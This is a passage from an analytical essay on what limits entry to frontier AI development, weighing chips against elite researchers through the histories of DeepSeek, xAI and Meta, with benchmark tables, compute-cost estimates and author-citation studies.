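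DeepSeek may have had more chips than that. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a second interview with Liang from July 2024, cites a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. Even 10,000 A100s were a lot for a small team. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3 lists 148 authors under research and engineering alone, or about 68 A100s per author. The Tülu 3 team at Ai2 had at most 30 chips per author. Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use the training cluster without asking for approval.

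DeepSeek did not need outside investors at first either. Liang told 于 that venture capitalists wanted to turn research into products too quickly, so High-Flyer funded DeepSeek from its research budget. Few AI start-ups have the backing of a hedge fund that once managed over 100 billion yuan, so DeepSeek is weak evidence that an ordinary start-up could do the same.

### What V3's $5.6 million leaves out

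DeepSeek became famous for the low cost of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but saves computation by using only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which is the basis for the $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so this amounts to about 57 days. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 American rules.

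The figure covers one successful training effort. It leaves out earlier research, trial runs, data and salaries, and it counts chips at an hourly rate, although a developer that owns its chips pays for them upfront. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reports that experts put the true compute cost closer to half a billion dollars, about 90 times as much.

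Part of the missing cost went into V2, released in May 2024. For V2, DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a model keeps in memory while it processes text. According to ChinaTalk, this cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. Liang said a young researcher had the idea and a team then spent months making it work. Together with other changes, it made V2 42.5% cheaper to train than DeepSeek's previous model. V3 reused the method, so its low training cost depended on experiments DeepSeek had already paid for.

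High-Flyer's 2021 cluster shows roughly how much compute DeepSeek had for such experiments. Its 10,000 A100s could supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If an H800, the chip used to train V3, does about three times the work of an A100, that is enough for ten V3 runs a year. DeepSeek could therefore use most of its compute on ideas that failed and still have enough left for a large training run.

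A newcomer that only wants to repeat V3's published method needs closer to the $5.6 million. Liang made the same distinction in 2023, saying that replication takes only a few training attempts with public papers and code, while research costs more because it needs many experiments and comparisons, as well as better staff.

### How close DeepSeek came

DeepSeek gained on OpenAI quickly during 2024. The last column of this table gives the time between the rival model's release and DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek made the comparisons itself.

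| DeepSeek model | Paper | Authors | Comparison | Months behind that rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 | Better than GPT-3.5 | 14 |
| V2 | May 2024 | 156 | Among the best open models | – |
| Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 39 | Level with GPT-4 Turbo in code and mathematics | 7 |
| V3 | December 2024 | 197 | Comparable to GPT-4o | 7 |
| R1 | January 2025 | About 200 | Comparable to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning | 1 |

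DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The one-month gap makes DeepSeek look slightly closer than it was, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. The gap also applies only to reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek then released V3.1 in August 2025, V3.2 in December 2025 and a preview of V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3 (DeepSeek, 2025). DeepSeek said V4 rivalled the leading closed models on major benchmarks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran its own benchmarks and put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In an earlier evaluation, published by the standards agency NIST, CAISI had also found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones.

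Eight months is a longer lag than R1's, but the two figures come from different tests, so they do not prove that DeepSeek fell further behind. In the same month, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model with 552 billion parameters. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. DeepSeek has therefore stayed within a year of the leaders over at least two generations, though American officials accuse Chinese developers of keeping up partly by extracting knowledge from American models.

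### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution at Stanford studied the people who wrote the five papers in the table. They identified 223 authors and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that lists each author's papers, citations and the institutions named on those papers. They found profiles for 211 authors and affiliations for 201. Thirty-one people contributed to all five papers, a group Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team. Thirty of them worked only on research and engineering, and the other also labelled data.

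The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that adds the papers on V3.2 and V4:

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Key Team | 31 | 31 |
| Key Team members only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
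| Median citations, Key Team | 501 | About 1,200 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had never listed a foreign institution on a paper. In the first study, 49 authors had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for only one year. So DeepSeek did not rely on people with long careers in the United States, although authors with American affiliations had more citations than the rest.

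The exact shares are less reliable because author profiles are hard to get right for Chinese researchers, many of whom share a name. In *Research on the Applicability of Author Identifiers in Scientific Paper Databases*, Shi, Deng and colleagues (2024) checked several catalogues against the verified publications of 825 Chinese scientists. OpenAlex was the least accurate, at 51.2%, while the commercial database Scopus reached 85.2%. The sample was mostly young scientists from all the natural sciences, so the error rate for AI researchers may differ. OpenAlex warns that it sometimes splits one person's work across several profiles or merges different people's work into one.

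The Hoover data show signs that OpenAlex merged the profiles of different people. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a maker of fuel cells. The study also shows Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, while the profile that ChinaTalk translated describes a career spent in China. OpenAlex has probably confused him with someone of the same name. Merged profiles give people foreign affiliations and citations that are not theirs, which makes DeepSeek's staff look more international and more distinguished than they are. Split profiles have the opposite effect, and a year abroad that produced no paper does not appear in the data.

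The Key Team figures show how much the records can change. Both studies list 31 people, and anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, so the two teams are the same. Yet the number who had only been at Chinese institutions fell from 14 in the first study to 10 in the second. Either at least four of them took up posts abroad within about a year, or the data changed. The second study also gives the team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, while the first study gives 501.

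Authorship does not prove that someone still works at DeepSeek either. Guo Daya, one of the 31, had moved to ByteDance by the month V4 came out.

### What the citations show

Many news reports credited DeepSeek's success to young and untested researchers. Zegart and Johnston dispute this by comparing DeepSeek's researchers with the 265 people who wrote the document OpenAI published with its o1 model.

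| | Median citations | Mean citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 249 | 1,059 | 7 |
| DeepSeek's Key Team | 501 | 1,554 | 10 |
| OpenAI's o1 authors | 338 | 4,403 | 6 |

They conclude that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published than their counterparts at OpenAI, but this compares DeepSeek's selected Key Team with everyone on the o1 list. Among all authors, OpenAI leads on median citations and DeepSeek leads slightly on the h-index, so the typical author was about equally established at both companies. OpenAI's mean citation count is four times DeepSeek's because a few of its people have enormous numbers of citations. DeepSeek came close to the frontier without researchers as widely cited as those at the top of OpenAI's list.

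Citation counts, like lists of conference authors, are a poor guide to who can run a large training effort, partly because success itself produces citations. Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, when V2 had been out for nine months, so their figures already include some citations that came from DeepSeek's own fame. The Key Team's median then rose by at least 70% in about a year, with the same members.

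### Two readings of DeepSeek

On one reading of this history, a newcomer does not need elite experience. Liang told 于 in 2023 that experience helps with short-term goals but matters less in the long run than ability, creativity and enthusiasm. In the 2024 interview he said that DeepSeek's staff were mostly new graduates, fourth- or fifth-year doctoral students and people a few years out of university. He also said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. If Hoover's data are right about the foreign careers, they conflict with this, but errors in OpenAlex could explain much of the conflict.

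DeepSeek's staff gained experience quickly, however. When R1 came out, the company was about 20 months old, and the same 31 people had contributed to five papers on large models. Luan had said that some of the best people in the field had three or four years of experience. DeepSeek also borrowed staff from High-Flyer, which had been running a 10,000-chip cluster since 2021. The team started without experience in frontier language models, but it had colleagues who knew the hardware, and it could learn the rest on the job.

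The team could also concentrate on a narrow task. Fortune (2026) quotes Liang as saying "we do very few things". According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the company considered closing its consumer products because it put so little work into them. About 150 researchers and engineers can achieve more at the frontier if they do not also have to run a large product business.

The other reading is that China already had elite researchers whom the usual counts missed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, followed up on a sample of 675 top-tier AI researchers to see whether Chinese researchers in the United States were going home. Everyone in the sample had written a paper for a leading conference in 2019, so it could not include people who were still undergraduates that year. Luan's estimate has a similar gap, because he could only name people he would trust, and he probably knew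 few young engineers in Hangzhou.

Liang holds something like this view. He said people underestimate China's best researchers because the country does so little basic innovation that they have few chances to show their ability. When the interviewer suggested that the world's top 50 researchers might all work elsewhere, he replied that "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves", which is closer to the first reading.

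ByteDance's offer shows that the market valued Guo as an elite researcher in 2026, after he had spent years at DeepSeek and worked on R1. That value could come from talent he already had or from what he learned on the job, so the offer supports the second reading less than it seems to. Citation counts from the end of 2022, before DeepSeek existed, would separate the two readings better than counts from 2025.

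Either way, the estimate of a few hundred suitable people worldwide is too low as a limit on entry, because either people can start without elite experience or China had elite researchers whom nobody had counted. If elite experience is unnecessary at the start, a rich company in a country with a few good universities could follow DeepSeek, provided it had the chips. If DeepSeek's researchers were a hidden elite, the company would also need something like China's thousands of machine learning researchers to choose from.

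The evidence best fits a mixture of explanations. DeepSeek recruited very able people from a large pool, and they gained experience on the job with plenty of compute. We don't know how many similar teams failed, so we can't infer from DeepSeek's success how often young teams with chips fall short. Liang expected only two or three of China's six other large-model start-ups to survive.

### The chip controls as a test

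American export controls come close to a natural experiment because they limited China's supply of chips but not its supply of researchers. The first rules, in October 2022, covered the A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold the H800 in China until new rules banned those sales in October 2023. Losing access to chips should have made little difference to Chinese developers if researchers were the binding constraint, but should have held them back even as their teams grew if compute was.

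DeepSeek's teams grew between the two Hoover studies, with 60% more people credited on its papers. Over the same period, its lag behind the frontier did not shrink and may have grown, from a few months for R1 to eight for V4. A shortage of compute would produce this pattern. But eight months is close to the average lag of seven that Epoch AI finds for Chinese models since 2023, so export controls on chips may also have had little effect on the gap.

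The test is weak because chips kept arriving. High-Flyer had bought its A100s before the controls existed. In leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, which ChinaTalk analysed, Liang said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and therefore needed Huawei's chips less than its Chinese rivals did. Huawei had still allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published an analysis of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies. According to 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*, the models' published weights contain traces consistent with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are also subject to the controls.

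Because of these leaks, the actual rules probably hurt less than a complete cut-off would have. DeepSeek had an early stock of advanced chips and then obtained more, at whatever extra cost and delay, so its success is not evidence that a developer can manage without them.

The controls may also have changed what the researchers worked on. Liang estimated in July 2024 that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed one doubling to model design and training methods and another to less efficient use of data. Such a gap makes a shortage of chips worse, because a developer with a quarter of a rival's chips and a quarter of its efficiency has only a sixteenth of its effective compute. DeepSeek could not easily buy more chips, so it had a strong reason to close the efficiency gap with ideas such as latent attention.

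### What Liang says about money, chips and people

In the 2024 interview, Liang said, "Money has never been the problem for us", and blamed the ban on advanced chips instead. He was hardly neutral, since chip restrictions are a more flattering explanation for trailing OpenAI than weak research. Yet he admitted in the same interview that Chinese methods were less efficient, and said that China's technology industry lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people.

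Money became more important later. DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round in May 2026, and Liang supplied 40% of the money, according to The Low Down. In November 2026 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reported a second round led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and put the money raised at 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.5 billion). DeepSeek had gotten close to the frontier on a hedge fund's research budget, but Liang evidently no longer thought that budget was enough to keep the company there.

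The Low Down also published a translated transcript of Liang's answers at the investor meeting. Liang has not confirmed it, but ChinaTalk reports that the leak made him so angry that he paused the next round. His reaction suggests the material is largely genuine.

According to the transcript, Liang told the investors that the shortage of AI talent was temporary. He argued that new industries are always short of people at first and that training solves the problem within two or three years, as it did with web developers. He thought the shortage had already eased greatly. Liang had a reason to play down the risk because he was asking for money, but he had argued since 2023 that China had plenty of suitable candidates, and DeepSeek's hiring is consistent with that claim.

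He also said that Chinese developers trailed mainly in high-quality labelled data, a bottleneck separate from researchers and chips. Such data consists of examples that skilled people have prepared or checked for use in post-training. His explanations for the gap were not fully consistent. At one point he said that DeepSeek could not afford as much labelling as American companies. Later he said that the existing capital was enough to expand at full speed, and that time was the limit because Chinese companies had started only about half a year earlier. He expected them to largely solve the problem within a year.

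In the meantime, half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. More researchers of their calibre would presumably have helped, but so would more experts in medicine, law or programming who could have taken over the labelling.

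## What happened at xAI and Meta when researchers left or arrived

DeepSeek's staff gained their experience on a large cluster, so the contribution of its people cannot be separated from that of its chips. xAI and Meta are better test cases because both already had enormous amounts of compute when their research leadership changed. By the end of March 2026, all eleven of Elon Musk's cofounders at xAI had reportedly left. Meta hired a new team in mid-2025, after releasing a model that most people considered a failure. If researchers limit a company with plenty of chips, xAI should have fallen behind after its cofounders left, and Meta should have caught up after its recruits arrived.

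Meta caught up ten to fifteen months after its hiring campaign began. xAI also fell behind, mostly while some founders were still there, but it was close to the frontier again less than five months after the last founder left. So a company with chips evidently needs good researchers, but it can replace even famous ones faster than the scarcity claim implies.

### A famous team and a fast data centre

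In 2023, Musk recruited his xAI co-founders from the companies he wanted to overtake. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among their former employers. Igor Babuschkin, from DeepMind, became chief engineer. Jimmy Ba had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. That paper has more than 95,000 citations. DeepSeek's central researchers typically had far fewer citations, so xAI was a much clearer test of what a group of elite researchers could do.

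xAI also had chips. Amanda Liang, in *Musk's xAI exit shows Anthropic's AI strength*, describes how the company turned an empty lot in Memphis, Tennessee, into the Colossus data centre in 122 days. Training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said such a project would normally take four years. Colossus eventually held about 220,000 chips.

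xAI went from nothing to first place in about two years. Grok 3 topped LMArena's user ratings in February 2025. In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 73 on Artificial Analysis's (2026) Intelligence Index, three points ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The index combines many benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis tests every major developer's models itself, so the scores are more independent than those developers publish. xAI had both elite researchers and a huge cluster, so its success is consistent with either a shortage of researchers or a shortage of computing power limiting entry.

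### The founders leave

By March 2026 xAI had fallen behind its rivals. Musk admitted on 13 March that its coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. He wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). xAI's own staff often wrote code with Claude, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026).

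Most of the departures came too late to be the cause. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, five months before Grok 4 led the index. Tony Wu, who ran the reasoning team, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, and Ba resigned within a day. By mid-March nine of the eleven had gone, along with about a dozen senior engineers. Manuel Kroiss, the head of pretraining, and Ross Nordeen, an operations manager close to Musk, left before the end of the month.

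Quiroz-Gutierrez's figures imply that at least six of the eleven co-founders still worked at xAI at the start of February, about six weeks before Musk said the company needed rebuilding. A frontier model takes months to develop, so a team that still included many of the founders had made the products he was criticising. The founders who left earlier may have mattered more than their number suggests, but the departures in February and March cannot explain a slump that came before them.

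The slump may instead explain the departures. Ba reportedly left amid tension over demands to improve the models. The Next Web suggests that researchers whose product had failed had little reason to stay for the rebuilding when competitors would pay them so well. Musk, however, said the exits were part of a planned reorganisation, because some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones.

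The departures did hurt xAI. Macrohard, its project to build an agent that could do any office job, stopped when its leader, Toby Pohlen, left a few weeks after taking charge. Musk was also short of replacements. He and a colleague went back through old applications, and he apologised publicly to the talented people xAI had turned away. Returning to rejected applicants is odd if only a few hundred people in the world are worth hiring. xAI had either overlooked good candidates or lowered its standards.

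xAI's problem was not a shortage of money. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought it on 2 February in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. In May Musk announced that xAI would stop operating as an independent company, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that it took the name SpaceXAI in July.

### Renting chips to a rival

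In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to lease all of the original cluster, now called Colossus 1, to Anthropic, which Musk had called "evil" earlier that year. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* puts the cluster's size at over 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts. Anthropic was so short of compute that it had been limiting its paying customers' use of Claude.

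The lease strongly suggests that Anthropic lacked chips and xAI lacked something else. A developer whose progress depended on more chips would be unlikely to rent 220,000 of them to a competitor. xAI therefore resembles the company in the earlier toy example whose output would not rise with more chips, and Anthropic resembles the one whose output would.

But there were also financial reasons for the lease. xAI was losing about $6 billion a year, and analysts at the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities estimated that the lease could bring in $5–6 billion a year. The income was especially welcome because SpaceX was about to go public.

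Colossus 1 may also have been poor at training. It combined roughly 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s. In a large training run, no chip can begin the next calculation until all have finished the current one, so the fast chips spend much of their time waiting for the slow ones. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI reportedly got only 11% of the cluster's theoretical computing power, while Meta and Google typically get 40% or more from their own clusters. At 11%, 220,000 chips do about as much work as 60,500 similar chips at 40%. So xAI's lead in compute was probably much smaller than its chip count suggested.

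The article's headline overstates the problem by saying that xAI couldn't train Grok on Colossus 1, because the article itself describes xAI moving its main training work from there to a newer site. More than two thirds of the chips were H100s, so xAI could have run its largest jobs on those alone and used the rest for experiments and serving users.

Low utilisation can also come from weak software, which good engineers can fix. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Musk's team spent six to eight months rewriting the programs for training, reinforcement learning and running the models, with help from engineers who had worked on SpaceX's satellites and rockets. To the extent that weak software was the cause, the hardware problem was also a shortage of skill, but of systems engineers rather than the research leaders that the scarcity claim is about.

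The replacement, Colossus II, uses only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it should not have the waiting problem. Yet SpaceX rents out part of that cluster too. According to 凤凰网, which cites a SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator, the agreement with Anthropic covers about 325,000 chips. If that total includes all of Colossus 1, about 105,000 of the chips are in Colossus II, where SpaceX trains its own models. This part of the lease is better evidence that chips were not the company's main shortage, because SpaceX could have used these chips for training.

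### Close to the frontier without the founders

Observers dismissed xAI's prospects in the spring. The Next Web argued that "no amount of capital can rebuild a research culture" after its creators leave. In May, Amanda Liang wrote that Musk had stopped competing to build frontier models.

The models released that summer contradicted both. In July, Grok 4.5 placed fourth with a score of 54, 16 points above Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). On 12 August, less than five months after the last founder left, Grok 4.6 scored 61. That was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.6 also cost at least 60% less per token than either model.

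So the eleven founders were not indispensable, but that does not mean chips had replaced researchers. In March, xAI hired two people from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. SpaceX partnered with Cursor in April, with an option to buy it, and on 15 August completed the purchase for $60 billion. That was about twice Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation the previous November, and enough to build 1.4 to 2 gigawatts of data centres. The price covered Cursor's product and customers as well as its staff.

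Musk had complained in March about xAI's weakness in coding. Three months into the partnership with Cursor, Grok 4.5 matched GPT-5.5 on a test of coding agents. The timing suggests that Cursor helped, although nobody has published a measure of how much. If it did, xAI's recovery is a second example of a company improving after new people arrived. Pearl reports that 45 of Cursor's staff left between April and August, but that Cursor's headcount still grew.

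The founders' earlier work may also have contributed to the recovery after they left, because departing researchers take their know-how with them but leave behind the code, data and trained models. On 8 April, less than two weeks after Nordeen left, Musk said that Colossus II was training seven models. Kroiss's pretraining team had probably prepared some of those runs. A newcomer without existing code, data and models might need much longer than five months.

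Compute also played a part. SiliconANGLE reports that Grok 4.6 came only a month after Grok 4.5, and that one of its main improvements was a longer training run on an AI-generated dataset.

xAI has had more trouble staying level. In September it released Grok 4.7, with a larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on seven benchmarks. Grok was ahead on three, including legal work and electrical engineering, and behind on four. The widest gap was on computer tasks that take several hours, where Grok scored 38.0% and Fable 57.9%. These are the company's own figures, which makes the admission of a gap more credible than the wins.

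When a user asked in November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, Musk said it could not, but he expected Grok 5 to do so, perhaps in two or three months. Grok 5 was late despite the group's compute. In November 2025, Musk said it had 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base models of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and its release was planned for the first quarter of 2026. It was still not out in early December. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that the group had also laid off around 60 people who worked on its image and video tool.

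### Meta's failed model and its new team

Meta's troubles began with Llama 4 in April 2025. Its two versions, Maverick and Scout, scored 18 and 13 on the Intelligence Index. Meta later admitted that it had published benchmark results from special versions of the model that ordinary users could not get (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

A lack of chips is unlikely to explain this failure, since few developers could have outspent Meta. Fortune reported that the company spent $17 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure and data centres.

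Zuckerberg responded by bringing in new leaders and researchers. In June 2025 Meta bought its stake in Scale AI for $14.3 billion, less than Meta's capital spending that quarter. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to The Stack, Shengjia Zhao, who had worked at OpenAI, became chief scientist, and Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub, led products and applied research. Meta then offered researchers at rival companies the very large pay packages described earlier.

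Meta's chips helped it recruit. Zuckerberg told investors that people who joined would have "unparalleled compute", and Meta was planning a one-gigawatt cluster called Prometheus and another, Hyperion, that could grow to five gigawatts. A start-up offering the same salaries without the clusters would presumably have hired fewer of these people, so Meta's campaign does not show how many researchers high pay alone would attract.

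### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that it had essentially closed the gap to the frontier in one release. Meta's own figures were less favourable on some tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where Muse Spark scored 89.5% against 92.7% to 94.3% for those three rivals. Meta acknowledged that it was behind on coding and on long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

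That weakness proved important. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the first Muse Spark a score of 43 on the version of the index in use by July, compared with 51 for GPT-5.4. That model had seemed to close the gap in April, but on the newer tests Muse Spark was eight points behind one of its rivals from that month. Muse Spark 1.1 matched GPT-5.4's score in July, at least three months after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. By then the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60.

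Meta closed most of the remaining distance by September. The table shows how far each new model from Meta and xAI was from the highest score at the time:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 60 (Fable 5) | 6 |
| 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 (Fable 5) | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 57 | 63 (Opus 5) | 6 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | 61 | 63 (Opus 5) | 2 |
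| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | 62 | 66 (Fable 5.1) | 4 |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 (Opus 5.5) | 2 |

A revision of the index lowered all scores between September and October, so only the gaps between scores are comparable across the table. The version of Muse Spark 1.3 that developers could buy at launch scored 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

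Meta described its model slightly more favorably than the index scores support. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Wang called Muse Spark 1.3 "competitive" with Fable 5.1 and "better than" GPT-5.6 Sol. On the index, the preview version scored four points below Fable 5.1 and one point above Sol, while the public version tied with Sol. The chart in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) compares the model with Sol and Opus 5 but leaves out Fable 5.1, which had the highest score.

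Still, the independent scores put Meta near the frontier. In a ranking of developers published two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Meta third and SpaceXAI fourth. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that in October Muse Wonder Full beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by three points and only Opus 5.5 scored higher, which made Meta the second-best developer on this index.

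Meta did not hold second place for long. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on 17 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon a day later. If the October order still held, Opus 5.5 was also ahead of Muse Wonder Full, which left Meta's model fifth at best and Meta fourth at best among developers. Meta's November release, Muse Ember, could not improve that ranking. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents it as a cheap model for routine work, and it matches the best score of Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

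Meta has stayed close to the frontier since at least September. A few months is too short to call this sustained entry, though five better models in seven months are stronger evidence than one good score.

### How much of Meta's recovery came from the new staff

Meta's compute grew along with its team. The company expected to spend about $72 billion on data centres in 2025, five times the price of the Scale stake. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, the gigawatt-scale site. Comparing Llama 4 with Muse Wonder therefore doesn't separate the effect of the new researchers from that of the new data centre.

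Muse Spark is a better test, because Meta deliberately made it small. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the team rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months, changing the model's design, the training procedure and the choice of data. To measure the gain, the team trained a series of small models and fitted a curve relating compute to performance. From that curve, it estimated that the new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute Maverick had used.

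Meta's gain in compute efficiency is the best evidence that its new staff made a difference, because it measures how well Meta used its compute rather than how much it had. A tenfold gain is worth as much as ten times the chips, so nine months of better research achieved what would otherwise have required a very large construction project.

But Meta measured the gain itself, against one of its weakest models. Methods improved across the industry that year, and DeepSeek had published many of its own, so Meta's previous team would probably have become more efficient too. The rebuilding also required many experiments, and Meta had the chips to run them. A small company with the same researchers might have had the same ideas but could not have tested them as quickly.

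The jump from 18 points to 52 also overstates the effect because Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, while Llama 4 answered immediately. Reasoning raises scores on the index a lot. OpenAI and DeepSeek already had such models, and DeepSeek had published its method, so any competent team at Meta would surely have added reasoning to its next model.

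### Luck, management and short memories

Chance explains some of what happened at both companies. Accounts of xAI usually start from Grok 4, its best result, and accounts of Meta from Llama 4, its worst. Companies tend to do worse after an unusually good result and better after an unusually bad one, even if nobody joins or leaves. This effect, called regression to the mean, pushes results in the same direction that the talent explanation predicts, but two companies are too few to estimate its size.

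Google was seventh among developers in the September ranking and had the top model less than eight weeks later, despite losing two famous researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper. Google could absorb these losses more easily than xAI could because it has thousands of other researchers and its own chips, but its rise is still a reason not to attribute a few months of ranking changes to a few people.

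Management changed as well. Meta created a new lab under a new leader and stopped giving away its best models. In March 2026 it set up a separate engineering group under Maher Saba, a vice-president from its virtual-reality business, to improve the data its models learn from. Better organisation could have raised the output of the researchers Meta already had. xAI merged with SpaceX, which brought in more money and engineers from other fields. The Next Web blamed xAI's earlier troubles on organisation and argued that Musk's management suits hardware better than research, where the best people can easily leave.

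If that diagnosis is right, xAI had enough elite researchers in 2025 but used them badly. Hiring more would have helped little, and losing some did little harm as long as the company was reorganising anyway. From outside, this looks much like a shortage of researchers, because both leave a company with idle chips and disappointing models.

Cause and effect are easier to tell apart at Meta than at xAI. Meta decided to hire because Llama 4 had failed, and the improvement came after the hiring. At xAI, the slump, the departures and the rebuilding overlapped, and each could have prompted or worsened the others.

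### What this means for a company without chips

Unlike most newcomers, xAI and Meta had more chips than they could use well, so Meta's gains from its new team are weak evidence of what the same people could achieve with a few hundred chips. Mistral, which had experienced founders but only rented compute, is more like a typical newcomer, and it stayed behind the leaders.

The histories of xAI and Meta are encouraging for a rich company that already has the chips. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) noted in August that both companies had spent a long time in the second tier before they rejoined the leaders. Meta needed about ten months from its first big hires to release a respectable model and about fifteen to release a competitive one. xAI needed less time but started with working models and code. A company starting with neither researchers nor chips could probably hire a research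 team sooner than it could build a one-gigawatt data centre.

The recoveries also did not set back the developers that had lost people. Zhao had left OpenAI by the summer of 2025, and Meta was recruiting hard from its rivals, yet OpenAI was ahead of Meta in both April and September 2026. In the late summer of 2026, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI near the top of the index, with the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI just below them, and Google was back in first place by the end of October. If the world had only enough elite researchers for four or five teams, each new team near the frontier should have displaced an old one.

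## Why other well-funded efforts lagged

Apple, Amazon and Microsoft can afford to build a frontier model, but none of them had one of its own in late 2026. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two start-ups with famous founders from OpenAI, had raised billions of dollars without releasing one. A lack of researchers explains only part of this. The three large companies relied on other developers for their best models, and the start-ups had much less compute than the leaders.

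On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its Intelligence Index, most of which uses questions or answers that developers cannot see. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, led by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with 58 points. Google came next with 50, and the best models with downloadable weights scored 32. Thinking Machines reached 31 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Meta's Muse Wonder Full had trailed Opus 5.5 by two points earlier in October, but it scored no more than 50 on the new version.

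### Apple: rich but short of chips

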